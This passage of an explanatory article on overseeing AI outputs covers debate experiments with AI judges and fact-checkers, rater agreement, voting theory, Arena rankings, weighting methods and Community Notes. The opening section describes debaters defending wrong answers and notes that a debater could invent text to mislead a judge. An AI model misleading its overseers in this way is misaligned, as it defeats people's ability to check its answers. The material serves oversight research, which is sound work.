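| Larger model | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Smaller model | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | Not tested |

Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the one for 20 checks, which comes from only 39. Both judges' error rates were 7.5 percentage points higher with two checks than with none. Some of the smaller changes, such as the smaller model's increase with one check, could be due to chance.

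The larger model's new mistakes mostly began with a wrong reply from the fact-checker. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment and did not mention a dispute, but the fact-checker replied "no" instead of "not addressed". This made a broadly accurate debater look dishonest. The smaller model more often checked a true but irrelevant statement by the debater defending the wrong answer, then took the confirmation as support for that answer.

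A judge who makes only a few checks still has a partial view, and must choose which facts to check and interpret the replies. A person could plausibly get both wrong, for example by trusting a flood report because its population figure is correct. But the judges here were models, so whether a few checks would mislead people in the same way is untested. The larger model was also right in 98% of debates without any checks, so its accuracy had much more room to fall than to rise.

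### What an opponent has to be able to show

A second advocate can expose a misleading selection only if they can show the judge the missing context. In the spaceship story, a debater can quote the line about the masters' plan to question the passengers. It is harder to show that the story never mentions bounty hunters because, as in Ought's experiment, the debater has no passage to quote. The judge has to trust the debater's statement, or reason that the other side would have quoted any mention of bounty hunters.

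The quotations also have to be verifiable. Khan and colleagues note that without their tool for checking quotations, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was true, and the judge would have no way to find out. Quotations from long stories are easy to check because software can match the words exactly. It is harder to verify that a quoted experiment was well designed.

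Judges must also be able to weigh what they are shown. In 38% of the debates that Michael's judges got wrong, they had missed a clear argument from the debater defending the correct answer. Presentation may also sway verdicts, and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) planned a trial with 400 people to test the effect of features such as jargon and wordiness. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) mathematically analyses people questioning an AI system and separates two kinds of failure. A check may pass a false claim even when the person carries it out properly, or the person may carry it out wrongly. Better evidence from an opponent reduces the first kind of failure but not necessarily the second.

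Kenton and colleagues' results fit this distinction. Debate gave AI judges little or no advantage over answering alone on questions in subjects such as mathematics and logic, where nothing was hidden from the judges but they were less capable than the debaters.

In the flood report, an opponent could show a lay rater the multiplication on page 31, and the rater could redo it with a calculator. The opponent could also quote the flood estimate based on twelve years of measurements, but the rater would need to know whether twelve years is enough, and two confident advocates could give opposite answers.

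## When is a combined vote more reliable than a single rater?

Lay raters may be right slightly more often than not even when they are unsure, for example about whether twelve years of river measurements are enough. Organisers collect many such judgements in the hope that the combined vote will be more accurate than a single rater. Whether it is depends on how often each rater is right and whether the raters make the same mistakes.

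### The jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet described conditions under which a majority vote is more reliable than a single rater. His jury theorem assumes that raters choose between two answers, one of which is correct, and that each rater has the same chance, above 50%, of choosing correctly. It also assumes that raters err independently, so one rater's mistake on an item doesn't make another rater more likely to get that item wrong. Votes count equally, and the majority decides. Under these conditions, an odd-numbered group becomes more accurate as it grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%.

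Suppose three raters are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. With eleven raters, it is right about 75% of the time. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, the majority gets worse as the group grows.

| Accuracy of each rater | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
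|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35.2% | 24.7% | about 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 75.3% | about 98% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 98.8% | over 99.9% |

The theorem applies to each item separately, so an average accuracy above 50% doesn't guarantee that voting helps. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time on the straightforward half of a batch of reports, but only 30% of the time on the misleading half. A single rater then averages 60% accuracy. A majority vote of eleven raters is correct on nearly all the straightforward reports but only 8% of the misleading ones, or 54% overall. Voting lowers overall accuracy here because it raises the error rate on the misleading reports from 70% to 92%.

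### The same fragment or different ones

A shared partial view produces misleading items of this kind. If eleven people read only the introduction to the flood report, they will probably all approve it, because none of them sees page 31. Their errors are not independent, even if they never speak to each other.

Giving each rater a different fragment means they no longer all miss the same parts, but a majority vote may then overrule the few who find a fault. Suppose eleven raters each read five random paragraphs of a 20-paragraph report that has one faulty paragraph. Assume that a rater who reads the faulty paragraph objects 60% of the time, and that one who doesn't objects by mistake 5% of the time. The table compares three rules for rejecting a report.

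| Rule for rejecting | Faulty reports caught, same five paragraphs for all | Faulty reports caught, separate random samples | Sound reports wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least six of eleven object | 19% | 1% | almost 0% |
| At least two object | 33% | 64% | 10% |
| At least one objects | 57% | 90% | 43% |

When each rater reads a separate sample, about three of the eleven see the faulty paragraph, and the other eight outvote them. The raters' errors are independent, but each rater has only a 19% chance of objecting to the faulty report, so they don't meet the theorem's other condition, that each rater is more likely to be right than wrong. A majority vote does better when all the raters read the same paragraphs, although it still misses every fault outside them.

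Rejecting a report after two objections makes much better use of separate samples, but it also causes some false alarms. The organiser could reduce these by asking the people who objected to point to the fault and having others read the paragraph that contains it.

### The effective number of raters

Different fragments are more clearly useful when the organiser averages scores to estimate overall quality. If n raters make errors of the same typical size, and r is the correlation between any two raters' errors, their average is as precise as the average of this many independent raters:

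Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

At r = 0.2, eleven raters are equivalent to about 3.7 independent raters (11 / 3). A hundred are equivalent to 4.8, and adding more raters never raises the figure above five, because the formula approaches 1/r as n grows. At r = 0.5, the limit is two.

Part of this correlation can come from the fragment. Suppose each fragment is typically 5 points better or worse than its report on a 100-point scale, and each rater's personal error is typically 10 points. These errors have variances of 25 and 100. If everyone scores the same fragment, they share the first error, so r = 25 / 125 = 0.2. The average of eleven scores will typically be 5.8 points from the report's true score, and adding more raters cannot reduce this typical error below 5 points. If each rater scores a separately drawn fragment, r falls to zero and the typical error of the average falls to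 3.4 points.

Raters can also share errors for other reasons, such as a common misconception or the same taste for confident writing, and giving them separate fragments doesn't remove these causes. In the formula, r is the correlation between raters' errors. Their scores may also correlate because they both recognise good reports, which is desirable, so estimating r requires a reference judgement to identify the errors.

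### Several cheap labels in place of one expert

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast – But is it Good?*, popularised the practice of replacing an expert's label with several inexpensive ones. They paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to rate the emotions in 100 news headlines that six experts had already rated. They measured how closely each expert's ratings followed the average of the other five experts' ratings. They then averaged the workers' ratings and found that it took four workers, on average, to do as well as an expert.

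The number of workers needed to match an expert varied with the emotion. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but joy took seven and surprise took nine. For fear, even ten workers did not match an expert. The 7,000 ratings cost about $2.

This was a favourable case for a crowd because a headline is short enough to read in full, most adults can recognise anger, and the workers' errors apparently differed enough for averaging to cancel many of them. The workers' ratings were also compared with other people's opinions of the headlines. A rater looking for a calculation error in a technical report would have none of these advantages.

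### How often raters agree now

People who judge AI outputs often disagree. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen collected more than 150,000 labels from paid annotators for *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026). Five people compared each AI-written line of dialogue with a professional scriptwriter's line, and judged whether the AI's line matched in content and style and whether it was a reasonable reply. Average Cohen's kappa was 0.33, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items.

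*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) lists earlier studies in which two people picked the same answer in 60% to 77% of comparisons. It then measures how consistency grows with the number of raters. Ninety-four people rated pairs of AI answers to 100 prompts on a scale from 1 to 100, and about nine people rated each answer. Some read the answers and others heard a synthetic voice speak them.

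For the written answers, the intraclass correlation of a single rater was 0.241. If ICC₁ is that figure, the reliability of an average of k raters is:

ICC for k raters = k × ICC₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC₁)

This gives a reliability of 0.49 for three raters, 0.56 for four and 0.74 for nine. Koo and Li's proposed thresholds are 0.5 for moderate reliability and 0.75 for good, so a buyer of written preference data needs about four raters for moderate reliability and ten for good. Reaching 0.9 would take 29 raters. Developers who collect one vote per comparison therefore get quite noisy data, although a reward model can average out some of the noise across many comparisons.

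These figures predict how closely a second panel's average scores would match the first panel's, not how often either panel is right. Broukhim and colleagues also found that fairly consistent panels can still disagree with each other. The readers' average scores had a reliability of 0.74 and the listeners' 0.81, but the two panels preferred the same answer for only 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would give. Some of these disagreements probably came from pairs of nearly equal answers, since the panels agreed more often when both had a clear preference. But whether people read or heard the answers also affected which one they preferred.

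A single person picked the panel's winner 76% to 78% of the time when an AI model gave the two answers very different scores, but only 49% to 52% of the time when the scores were close. The researchers suggest assigning two raters to comparisons with very different scores and three to those with close scores. This would save money, but fewer people would check the comparisons with very different scores, including those where the model scored the worse answer much higher.

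### From votes to a ranking

On Arena, each visitor usually asks a different question and sees only two of the many available models. To combine these votes, the website uses the Bradley-Terry formula described earlier for reward models, but gives one score to each model instead of one to each answer. It displays the scores as ratings, R, on a scale where a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

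P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

The fitting procedure finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. It counts a tie as half a win for each side. The site anchors the scale by fixing the rating of one model.

Suppose model A has a rating of 1,100, B has 1,000 and C has 900. A 100-point gap means that the higher-rated model should win 64% of votes, as *RSI Arena* (2026) also explains for its similar scale. A should therefore beat B 64% of the time, and B should beat C equally often, at odds of about 1.78 to 1 in each case. The formula multiplies these odds to get 3.16 to 1 for A against C, so A should win 76% of the time, even if no visitor has compared the two.

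This makes efficient use of sparse votes. However, an Arena rating summarises which model visitors prefer across many questions, while the jury theorem concerns many people answering one question that has a correct answer.

### Votes that one score per model cannot fit

If a single score per model is enough, the odds must multiply in this way around every group of models. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, tested this on 15,001 Arena votes between 32 models, leaving out ties. No set of scores could account for about 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds. Random noise alone would produce about 2.5% on average, and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time. But the formula's predictions were only slightly worse than the best possible, and the evidence weakened when ties counted as half-wins (p = 0.06).

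Xing proposes limited attention as an explanation. Some differences between answers take more work to notice than others. A vote near 50–50 may mean that two answers are equally good, or that one is much better in a way that few raters noticed, and we cannot tell which from the votes alone.

In Xing's theoretical example, A is the best of three models, B is second and C is worst. A's advantages are hard to see, so it wins about 60% of votes against each of the others. C is visibly worse than B, so B wins 88% of votes against it. The majority picks the better model in every pair. But with 100 votes on each pair, B gets 128 wins and A gets 120, and the Bradley-Terry formula ranks B first. More votes of the same kind would only make this wrong ranking more certain.

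Inattention also increases the number of votes needed, even when the ranking is right. In Xing's model, halving the attention raters give to the relevant difference roughly quadruples the votes needed to tell which answer is better. If the difference lies entirely in a part that nobody reads, no number of votes is enough.

The Arena data do not show that attention caused the misfit, because they combine different voters and different questions. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) compared related and unrelated models using 1.8 million Arena votes, and found that votes between two versions of one model were more lopsided than their scores implied. Llama 3 70B beat its smaller sibling, Llama 3 8B, in 64.7% of their decisive votes, whereas their results against other models implied 60.3%. Attention alone would not predict this pattern, because near-copies should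 be hard to tell apart and inattentive voters ought to split almost evenly between them.

Bakshi and colleagues suggest that voters compare near-copies on the few details that differ, while a choice between unrelated models depends more on taste. Votes between related models also ended in ties more often, 43% to 44% of the time compared with 35% for unrelated models.

Correcting for family relationships barely changed the leaderboard, because about 89% of votes were between unrelated models. No model moved more than three places. The error matters more to a developer who wants to know how often a new version will beat the old one. In the researchers' simulations, about 260 direct votes between the two versions were enough to measure that win rate to within about three percentage points. An estimate from votes against other models stayed slightly off in the simulations, however many votes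 were collected.

### Standards that rise over time

Combining votes from different months assumes a vote means the same thing throughout. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested this on 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only models whose versions did not change and followed the same pairs over time. Visitors could choose the better answer, declare a tie or say both answers were bad.

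For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among fourteen pairs that visitors judged often in both years, the share rose in every pair, and overall it went from 15.5% to 23.3%. The choice between the two answers was more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes did not change, with a margin of error of about two points over the period.

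The same voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month, so a change in who visited the site cannot explain the whole rise. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. The rise persisted after Chen and colleagues controlled for the language, subject and difficulty of the questions. However, the public records did not include the questions themselves, so the controls could have missed some change in what people asked. Voters were probably comparing old models with the better ones they had since used.

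Unchanged reference models can correct this drift, but more votes would not, because the drift affects most voters in the same direction. When the researchers estimated the monthly drift from votes on other models and subtracted it, the average rise for a given model fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A developer who pools "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels from several years without such a reference would be mixing different standards. Preference votes seem less vulnerable to this drift.

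### How many votes it takes to change the leader

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. In a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two was enough. Both were losses by the second-placed model to models ranked 43rd and 45th. The ranking formula treats a loss to a much weaker model as strong evidence against the loser, so removing these two votes moved the second-placed model into first place.

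The same test on MT-bench, a set of 80 prepared questions with expert judges, required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. The judges' expertise may have contributed to this stability, but the two datasets also differ in other ways. MT-bench compared only six models, on questions chosen to tell them apart, while Chatbot Arena compared 64 models on whatever visitors asked.

Huang and colleagues also tested versions with language models as judges, and the results suggest that the questions and models matter more than the judges.

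| Dataset | Judges | Votes removed to change the leader | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language models | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |
| MT-bench | Language models | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |

Changing the judges makes some difference within each dataset, but the gap between the datasets is much larger. The test does not measure which ranking is more accurate.

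These are worst cases, because the researchers searched for the most damaging votes. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, used a similar search and found that reversing three votes could change the top-ranked model on Arena, compared with 46 on MT-bench. Changing up to 30 votes at random barely affected the overall order. Across their datasets, putting one model clearly ahead of another, after allowing for the margin of error, took on average about 13 times as many changes as swapping their places.

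The leading models in the Arena data were therefore nearly tied, and two unusual votes decided which came first. If the leaderboard had reported a shared first place, removing a few votes would have been much less likely to change the result. Careless voting is a more common risk than targeted removal. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

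### Raters who ask the same language model

Random votes tend to cancel out, but raters who copy their answers from the same language model repeat its mistakes, even if they have never met and see different fragments.

Suppose eleven independent raters are each right 60% of the time, and six of them start copying a language model that is right 70% of the time. Each of the six becomes more accurate, but because they are a majority and always agree, the verdict is always the model's answer, and the group's accuracy falls from 75% to 70%. If the six had instead reached 70% while still judging independently, the group would have been right 86% of the time. Copying would raise the group's accuracy if the model were right more than 75% of the time, but the organiser could then get the same verdicts by asking the model once, without paying eleven raters.

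Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, measured how often paid participants use language models. In July and August 2025, they gave 250 people in the United States a survey about drones and privacy, and recorded typing, pasting and switching between browser tabs. They counted anyone who appeared to have written at least one free-text answer with a language model's help. The share ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk, although every participant had an approval rate above 98%. They also cite an earlier estimate that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used language models on a summarising task.

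These figures probably overstate how often raters copy a verdict. Pasting helps with a written answer but saves little effort when the task is to click on the better of two texts. Some participants may also have used the model only to improve their wording, and Xu and Malkin had no independent record of who had used a model. But a rater who reads a chatbot's opinion in another window before clicking a button leaves no pasted text to find. Nobody in their survey used an AI agent that operates the browser on its own, but such agents were not yet widely available.

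Copying is a particular problem when people are judging AI outputs. Raters may consult a language model that shares the misconceptions of the model that wrote the answer, which could remove the independent check the organiser is paying for. Copying also makes the data look better, because raters who copy from the same source agree with each other, which raises kappa and the intraclass correlation.

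Simple countermeasures had mixed results. The researchers asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI and detected no language model use among them. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting instead, which reduced language model use but also lowered answer quality.

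## Does giving some votes more weight improve the verdict?

A majority vote gives a careless rater as much influence as a careful one. If an organiser knows how accurate each rater is, giving more weight to the more accurate raters' votes can improve the verdict.

### The best weight for a known accuracy

Nitzan and Paroush worked out the best weights in 1982. Suppose that raters judge independently, sound and unsound reports are equally common, and each rater is equally accurate on both. A rater who is right 90% of the time votes "sound" on 90% of sound reports and 10% of unsound ones. A "sound" vote from this rater therefore multiplies the odds that the report is sound by nine. For a rater with accuracy p, the factor is p / (1 − p).

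Because the raters err independently, the organiser can multiply their factors. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the weight of each vote is:

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

The organiser adds up the weights of the votes for each answer and picks the answer with the larger total. A rater who is right 50% of the time gets a weight of zero. One who is right 40% of the time gets a negative weight, which makes their vote count for the opposite answer.

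A rater who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. If five 60% raters disagree with the 90% rater, their combined weight is 2.03 and the 90% rater wins. If six disagree, their combined weight is 2.43 and they win. Both results are close, because the 90% rater has a 54% chance of being right against five opponents and a 44% chance against six.

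If one rater is right 90% of the time and six others are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 79.3% of the time and the weighted vote 90.1%. The weighted vote is only 0.1 percentage points more accurate than the best rater alone, so nearly all the benefit of weighting here comes from knowing which rater is most accurate.

Weighting votes by a single accuracy figure per rater works poorly when raters have a partial view, because their objections are stronger evidence than their approvals. In the earlier example of eleven raters who each read five random paragraphs out of 20, a rater objected to 19% of the reports with one faulty paragraph and 5% of the sound ones. An objection is therefore 3.75 times as likely if the report is faulty, which gives it a weight of 1.32. An approval is only 1.17 times as likely if the report is sound, so its weight is 0.16.

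If faulty and sound reports are equally common, two objections (2.64) outweigh nine approvals (1.41), but one objection (1.32) does not outweigh ten approvals (1.56). Rejecting a report after two objections is therefore the best rule in that example, as long as both kinds of mistake are equally serious. If only one report in five is faulty, the odds start at four to one in favour of "sound", which adds ln 4, or 1.39, to the weight of the approvals. The best rule then requires three objections.

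### Estimating accuracy when nobody knows the answers

Organisers rarely know how accurate their raters are. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates accuracy from the votes. It uses provisional verdicts to estimate how often each rater errs, uses those estimates to revise the verdicts, and repeats the two steps until the results barely change.

Suppose five raters judge seven reports as sound (S) or unsound (U).

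| Report | A | B | C | D | E | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | U | U | S | U | U | U |
| 2 | S | S | U | S | S | S |
| 3 | U | U | U | S | U | U |
| 4 | S | S | S | U | S | S |
| 5 | U | U | U | U | S | U |
| 6 | S | S | S | S | U | S |
| 7 | U | U | S | S | S | S |

The first set of verdicts comes from a majority vote. A and B each match the majority on six of the seven reports, which gives each a weight of ln 6, or 1.79. C, D and E each match it on five, which gives each a weight of ln 2.5, or 0.92. On report 7, A and B have a combined weight of 3.58 against 2.75 for the other three, so the verdict changes to "unsound", with a probability of 70%. The other six verdicts stay the same, each with a probability of about 99%.

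The next round uses these probabilities to re-estimate each voter's accuracy. A's vote on report 7, previously counted as wrong, now counts as 70% right. The accuracy estimates for A and B rise to 95%, and those for C, D and E fall to 61%. The probability that report 7 is unsound then rises to 99%, although nobody has looked at the report again.

This version gives each rater a single accuracy to keep the arithmetic short. The full method estimates how often each rater gives each answer when the truth is "sound" and when it is "unsound", so it can give their objections and approvals different weights. It also estimates how common each category is.

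The method works well if careless raters make scattered mistakes, as C, D and E did on the first six reports. It fails if most raters share an error. Suppose four raters read only the introductions to ten flood reports, four of which have a serious fault on a later page. Each of these raters mistakenly rejects one sound report, a different one in each case, and approves the other nine. A fifth rater reads every report in full and is always right.

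The majority verdict is "sound" for all ten reports. Measured against that verdict, the raters who read only the introductions appear to be 90% accurate, when their true accuracy is 50%, and the fifth rater appears to be 60% accurate, when the true figure is 100%. On each faulty report, four approvals with a combined weight of 8.79 therefore outweigh one objection with a weight of 0.41. A majority vote would also have approved these reports, but the weighted vote gives odds of more than 4,000 to 1 that they are sound. Raters who copy their answers from the same chatbot would also get high weights because they agree with each other.

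### Test questions with known answers

An organiser can avoid this circularity by mixing in some reports whose faults are already known, without telling raters which ones they are. Each rater's weight then depends on their score on these reports rather than on how often they agree with other raters. The four raters who read only the introductions would score about 50%, and the fifth close to 100%.

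However, short tests give unreliable weights. A rater who is right 60% of the time has a 4.6% chance of getting at least nine out of ten test questions right, so about nine in 200 such raters would appear to be at least 90% accurate. The formula also gives a perfect score an infinite weight. One remedy is to add an imaginary right answer and an imaginary wrong one to every score. Ten out of ten then becomes 11 out of 12, with a weight of 2.40. Longer tests reduce the noise but use up paid work. If ten of every 50 tasks are test questions, a fifth of the budget produces no new verdicts.

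The test questions also have to resemble the real work. If the organiser plants all the faults in the opening paragraphs, people who read only the introduction will score well. Raters also have to see as much of each report in the test as they will in the real work. A rater who scores 90% after reading whole reports should have much less influence on the verdict when they have seen only one paragraph.

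Test questions are worth the cost when raters are likely to make the same mistakes. When the main problem is random carelessness, the Dawid–Skene method can identify the weaker raters without test questions, provided there are enough votes. Organisers can also combine the two by fixing the known answers to the test questions and using the method to estimate the rest.

### Learned weights on small sets

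Estimating weights takes data, and a small set of items may not provide enough. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, compared several aggregation rules on collections of summaries, conversations and translations that people had already rated. The judges were five language models, so the results may not carry over to human raters. Ahn measured how closely the ranking produced by each rule matched the ranking from the human ratings, with 1 meaning the two were identical.

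| Collection | Items used | Plain average | Dawid–Skene | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 1,600 | 0.521 | 0.555 | 0.556 |
| News summaries | 50 | 0.526 | 0.529 | 0.550 |
| Conversations | 360 | 0.672 | 0.695 | 0.705 |
| Conversations | 50 | 0.668 | 0.678 | 0.696 |
| Translations | 19,725 | 0.416 | 0.423 | 0.426 |
| Translations | 50 | 0.402 | 0.399 | 0.409 |

Dawid–Skene did better than a plain average on every collection when it had all the items, but with 50 items it lost most of that advantage and did slightly worse on translations. On a five-point scale, its error table has 25 entries for each judge, and 50 items leave most of them nearly empty. AGORA, Ahn's own method, needs only five figures per judge. One measures how strongly the judge's scores follow the estimated quality of the items, and the other four describe how the judge uses the scale.

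The choice of judges also mattered. Ahn repeated the test with 30 randomly chosen panels of five models. With 50 items, Dawid–Skene did worse than the plain average on all three collections, and AGORA's lead over the average was at most 0.008. AGORA helped more when some judges agreed with the rest of the panel much less than others did. An organiser can check for such differences before collecting any reference judgements. If the raters all agree with each other about equally, a plain average of a small set is hard to improve on.

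Preference votes can have learned weights too. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, added a figure for each judge, σ, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)/σ))

Here s_A and s_B are the scores of the two answers. A judge with a small σ responds strongly to differences in quality, while one with a large σ is close to guessing. The fitting procedure estimates the scores and every judge's σ together, without any known correct verdicts. It ranked texts more accurately than averaging did, again with language models as judges.

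Qian and colleagues found that judges with a small σ also tended to be consistent, in that they rarely preferred A to B, B to C and then C to A. But a judge can be consistent for a bad reason, such as always picking the longer answer. If most of the panel shares that habit, the method cannot detect it.

### The "surprisingly popular" answer

The methods so far need many judgements from each rater. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed a rule that works with a single question. Each person gives an answer and predicts how other people will answer. The rule picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

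Their best-known example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because Philadelphia is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. In an invented set of responses, 65% of people say yes and predict on average that 80% of others will agree. The other 35% know that the capital is Harrisburg but also that it is an easy mistake to make, so they predict that 70% will say yes. The average prediction is 76.5% for "yes" and 23.5% for "no". Because the 35% who said no exceed the predicted 23.5%, "no" is "surprisingly popular" and wins, even though most people said yes.

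The rule relies on the true answer getting more votes than people expect. Suppose that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65% would say yes if it were not. People who are unsure which is true will predict a figure between 65% and 90%. If Philadelphia is not the capital, 65% say yes, which is below almost everyone's prediction, so "no" gets more votes than expected. If it were the capital, 90% would say yes, which is above the predictions. The rule can therefore favour a majority answer too. When Prelec and colleagues asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, the majority correctly said yes, and the rule kept that answer.

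This could help with partial views, because a few raters may have seen a fault that the rest missed. But it only works if those raters realise that the others have not seen it. Suppose each rater reads a different part of a faulty report, and 19% object. The raters who approve predict that 8% will object. If the objectors know that other people read other pages, they might predict 20%. The average prediction is then about 10%, and "unsound" wins because more raters objected than predicted.

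If the objectors instead assume that everyone read the faulty paragraph, they might predict that 80% will object. The average prediction then rises to about 22%, and "sound" wins. The votes are the same in both cases, so the verdict depends on whether the organiser told raters what the others could see. If every rater reads the same introduction, nobody knows about the fault, so there is no informed minority for the rule to favour. Small panels are also a problem, because with eleven raters one vote changes the actual share by nine percentage points.

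### How Community Notes combines its ratings

Community Notes, the volunteer fact-checking system on X, uses weighted aggregation on a large scale. Raters can call a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the system records as 1, 0.5 or 0. It then fits a model that predicts the rating that rater u gives to note n:

Predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is a baseline for all ratings.
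- i_u is the rater's generosity, or tendency to rate notes as helpful.
- i_n is the note's helpfulness after allowing for everything else in the formula.
- f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive if both are on the same side of zero and negative if they are on opposite sides.

The system places people close together on a scale when they rate the same notes similarly. In practice, the scale roughly matches the political left and right, although the system receives no information about anyone's politics.

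An invented example shows how this differs from counting votes. Ten equally generous people rate a note. The eight at position +1 rate it helpful (1) and the two at −1 rate it not helpful (0), so its average rating is 0.8. The model fits these ratings exactly if μ + i_n = 0.5 and f_n = 0.5. With a baseline μ of 0.2, the note's helpfulness i_n is 0.3. If 80% of the raters on each side had rated it helpful, the average would still be 0.8, but f_n would be zero and i_n would be 0.6. In effect, the model takes the midpoint between the two sides' average ratings, so each of the two raters on the smaller side counts four times as much as each of the eight.

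The real system also penalises large values, so that a few ratings do not sway its estimates too much. *Two Fault Lines* and another 2026 reconstruction, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, both use a penalty of 0.15 on generosity and helpfulness and 0.03 on the viewpoint positions. Because the viewpoint penalty is smaller, the model attributes approval to helpfulness only where a shared viewpoint does not explain it.

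The system publishes a note if i_n is at least 0.40. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, it labels a note "not helpful" at −0.08 or below, and any note in between needs more ratings. The 2022 version of the code used the same publication threshold but set the "not helpful" threshold at −0.05. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) explains that the current system adds further conditions. For example, f_n must be between −0.5 and 0.5, which excludes notes that appeal strongly to one side. In practice, a note also needs about ten ratings before it can appear.

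A published note can lose its status because the system keeps updating statuses as new ratings arrive (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026). Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* reports that a note correcting an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy reached helpful status in about three hours. The person who had posted the claim then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and it lost its status after about a day. The timing suggests that the campaign worked, although other people's ratings could also have contributed.

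### Rewarding raters who agree with the outcome

Community Notes also takes raters' records into account. According to *Contributor scores*, an older page of the program's documentation, new raters must rate at least ten notes before their ratings can count, and the system excludes contributors with very low helpfulness scores. Since September 2022, raters have gained points for matching a note's eventual status and lost points for contradicting it. New contributors must earn enough points before they can write notes.

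This scoring has the same weakness as the Dawid–Skene method, since it measures raters against a verdict they helped produce. People can also change their behaviour to score better. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined ratings from before and after the change. The share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained there moved closer to the centre on average. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between viewpoint and ratings fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

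Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as strategic conformity. A before-and-after comparison alone cannot establish that, because Twitter also changed ownership in October 2022, which may have affected who took part and what they rated. However, the researchers found that existing raters' positions shifted differently from those of people who joined after the change, so new arrivals do not fully explain the result.

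One proposal weights raters by how predictable their ratings are after the model adjusts for their viewpoint and generosity, so a rater who regularly disagrees with the majority could keep their influence. The new weights predicted unseen ratings better than the existing system did. But a predictable rater may still be wrong, so better predictions do not show that the published notes would be more accurate.

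### Why broad approval is not proof of truth

Requiring approval from opposed raters removes one kind of correlated error. If people on the left are too lenient towards notes that correct right-wing politicians, and people on the right are too lenient towards notes that correct left-wing ones, neither bias alone can easily get a note published. A note that both sides approve probably has some other merit, and accuracy is one likely candidate.

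The two sides can still share mistakes that have nothing to do with politics. Both may trust a calm tone, misread the same statistic or rate a note without opening its source. Both sides could approve a politely worded note that misquotes a government report. A true note can also fail because one side rejects it. The model then gives it a strong viewpoint position and a low helpfulness score, as it would for a partisan falsehood.

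*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines in which 97% were entirely accurate. Miller and colleagues work on Community Notes, but the study they cite is separate. The figure may be lower for other subjects, because medical claims often have authoritative sources that a note can link to.

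The accuracy of notes also doesn't measure how many false claims never receive one. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* reports that NewsGuard, which rates the credibility of news sites, found no published note on 93.1% of the false claims it identified about the 2026 US midterm elections. The report does not separate posts for which nobody wrote a note from posts whose notes failed to win enough support, though both happen. Agents of Influence's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, an account of building an AI note writer, warns that raters may not approve even an accurate, neutral correction.

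Some notes may fail because the viewpoint scale has only one dimension. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings, placing each rater and note on two dimensions. The first matched the political left-right divide. The second appeared to reflect trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets, and adding it improved the model's predictions of ratings not used to fit it.

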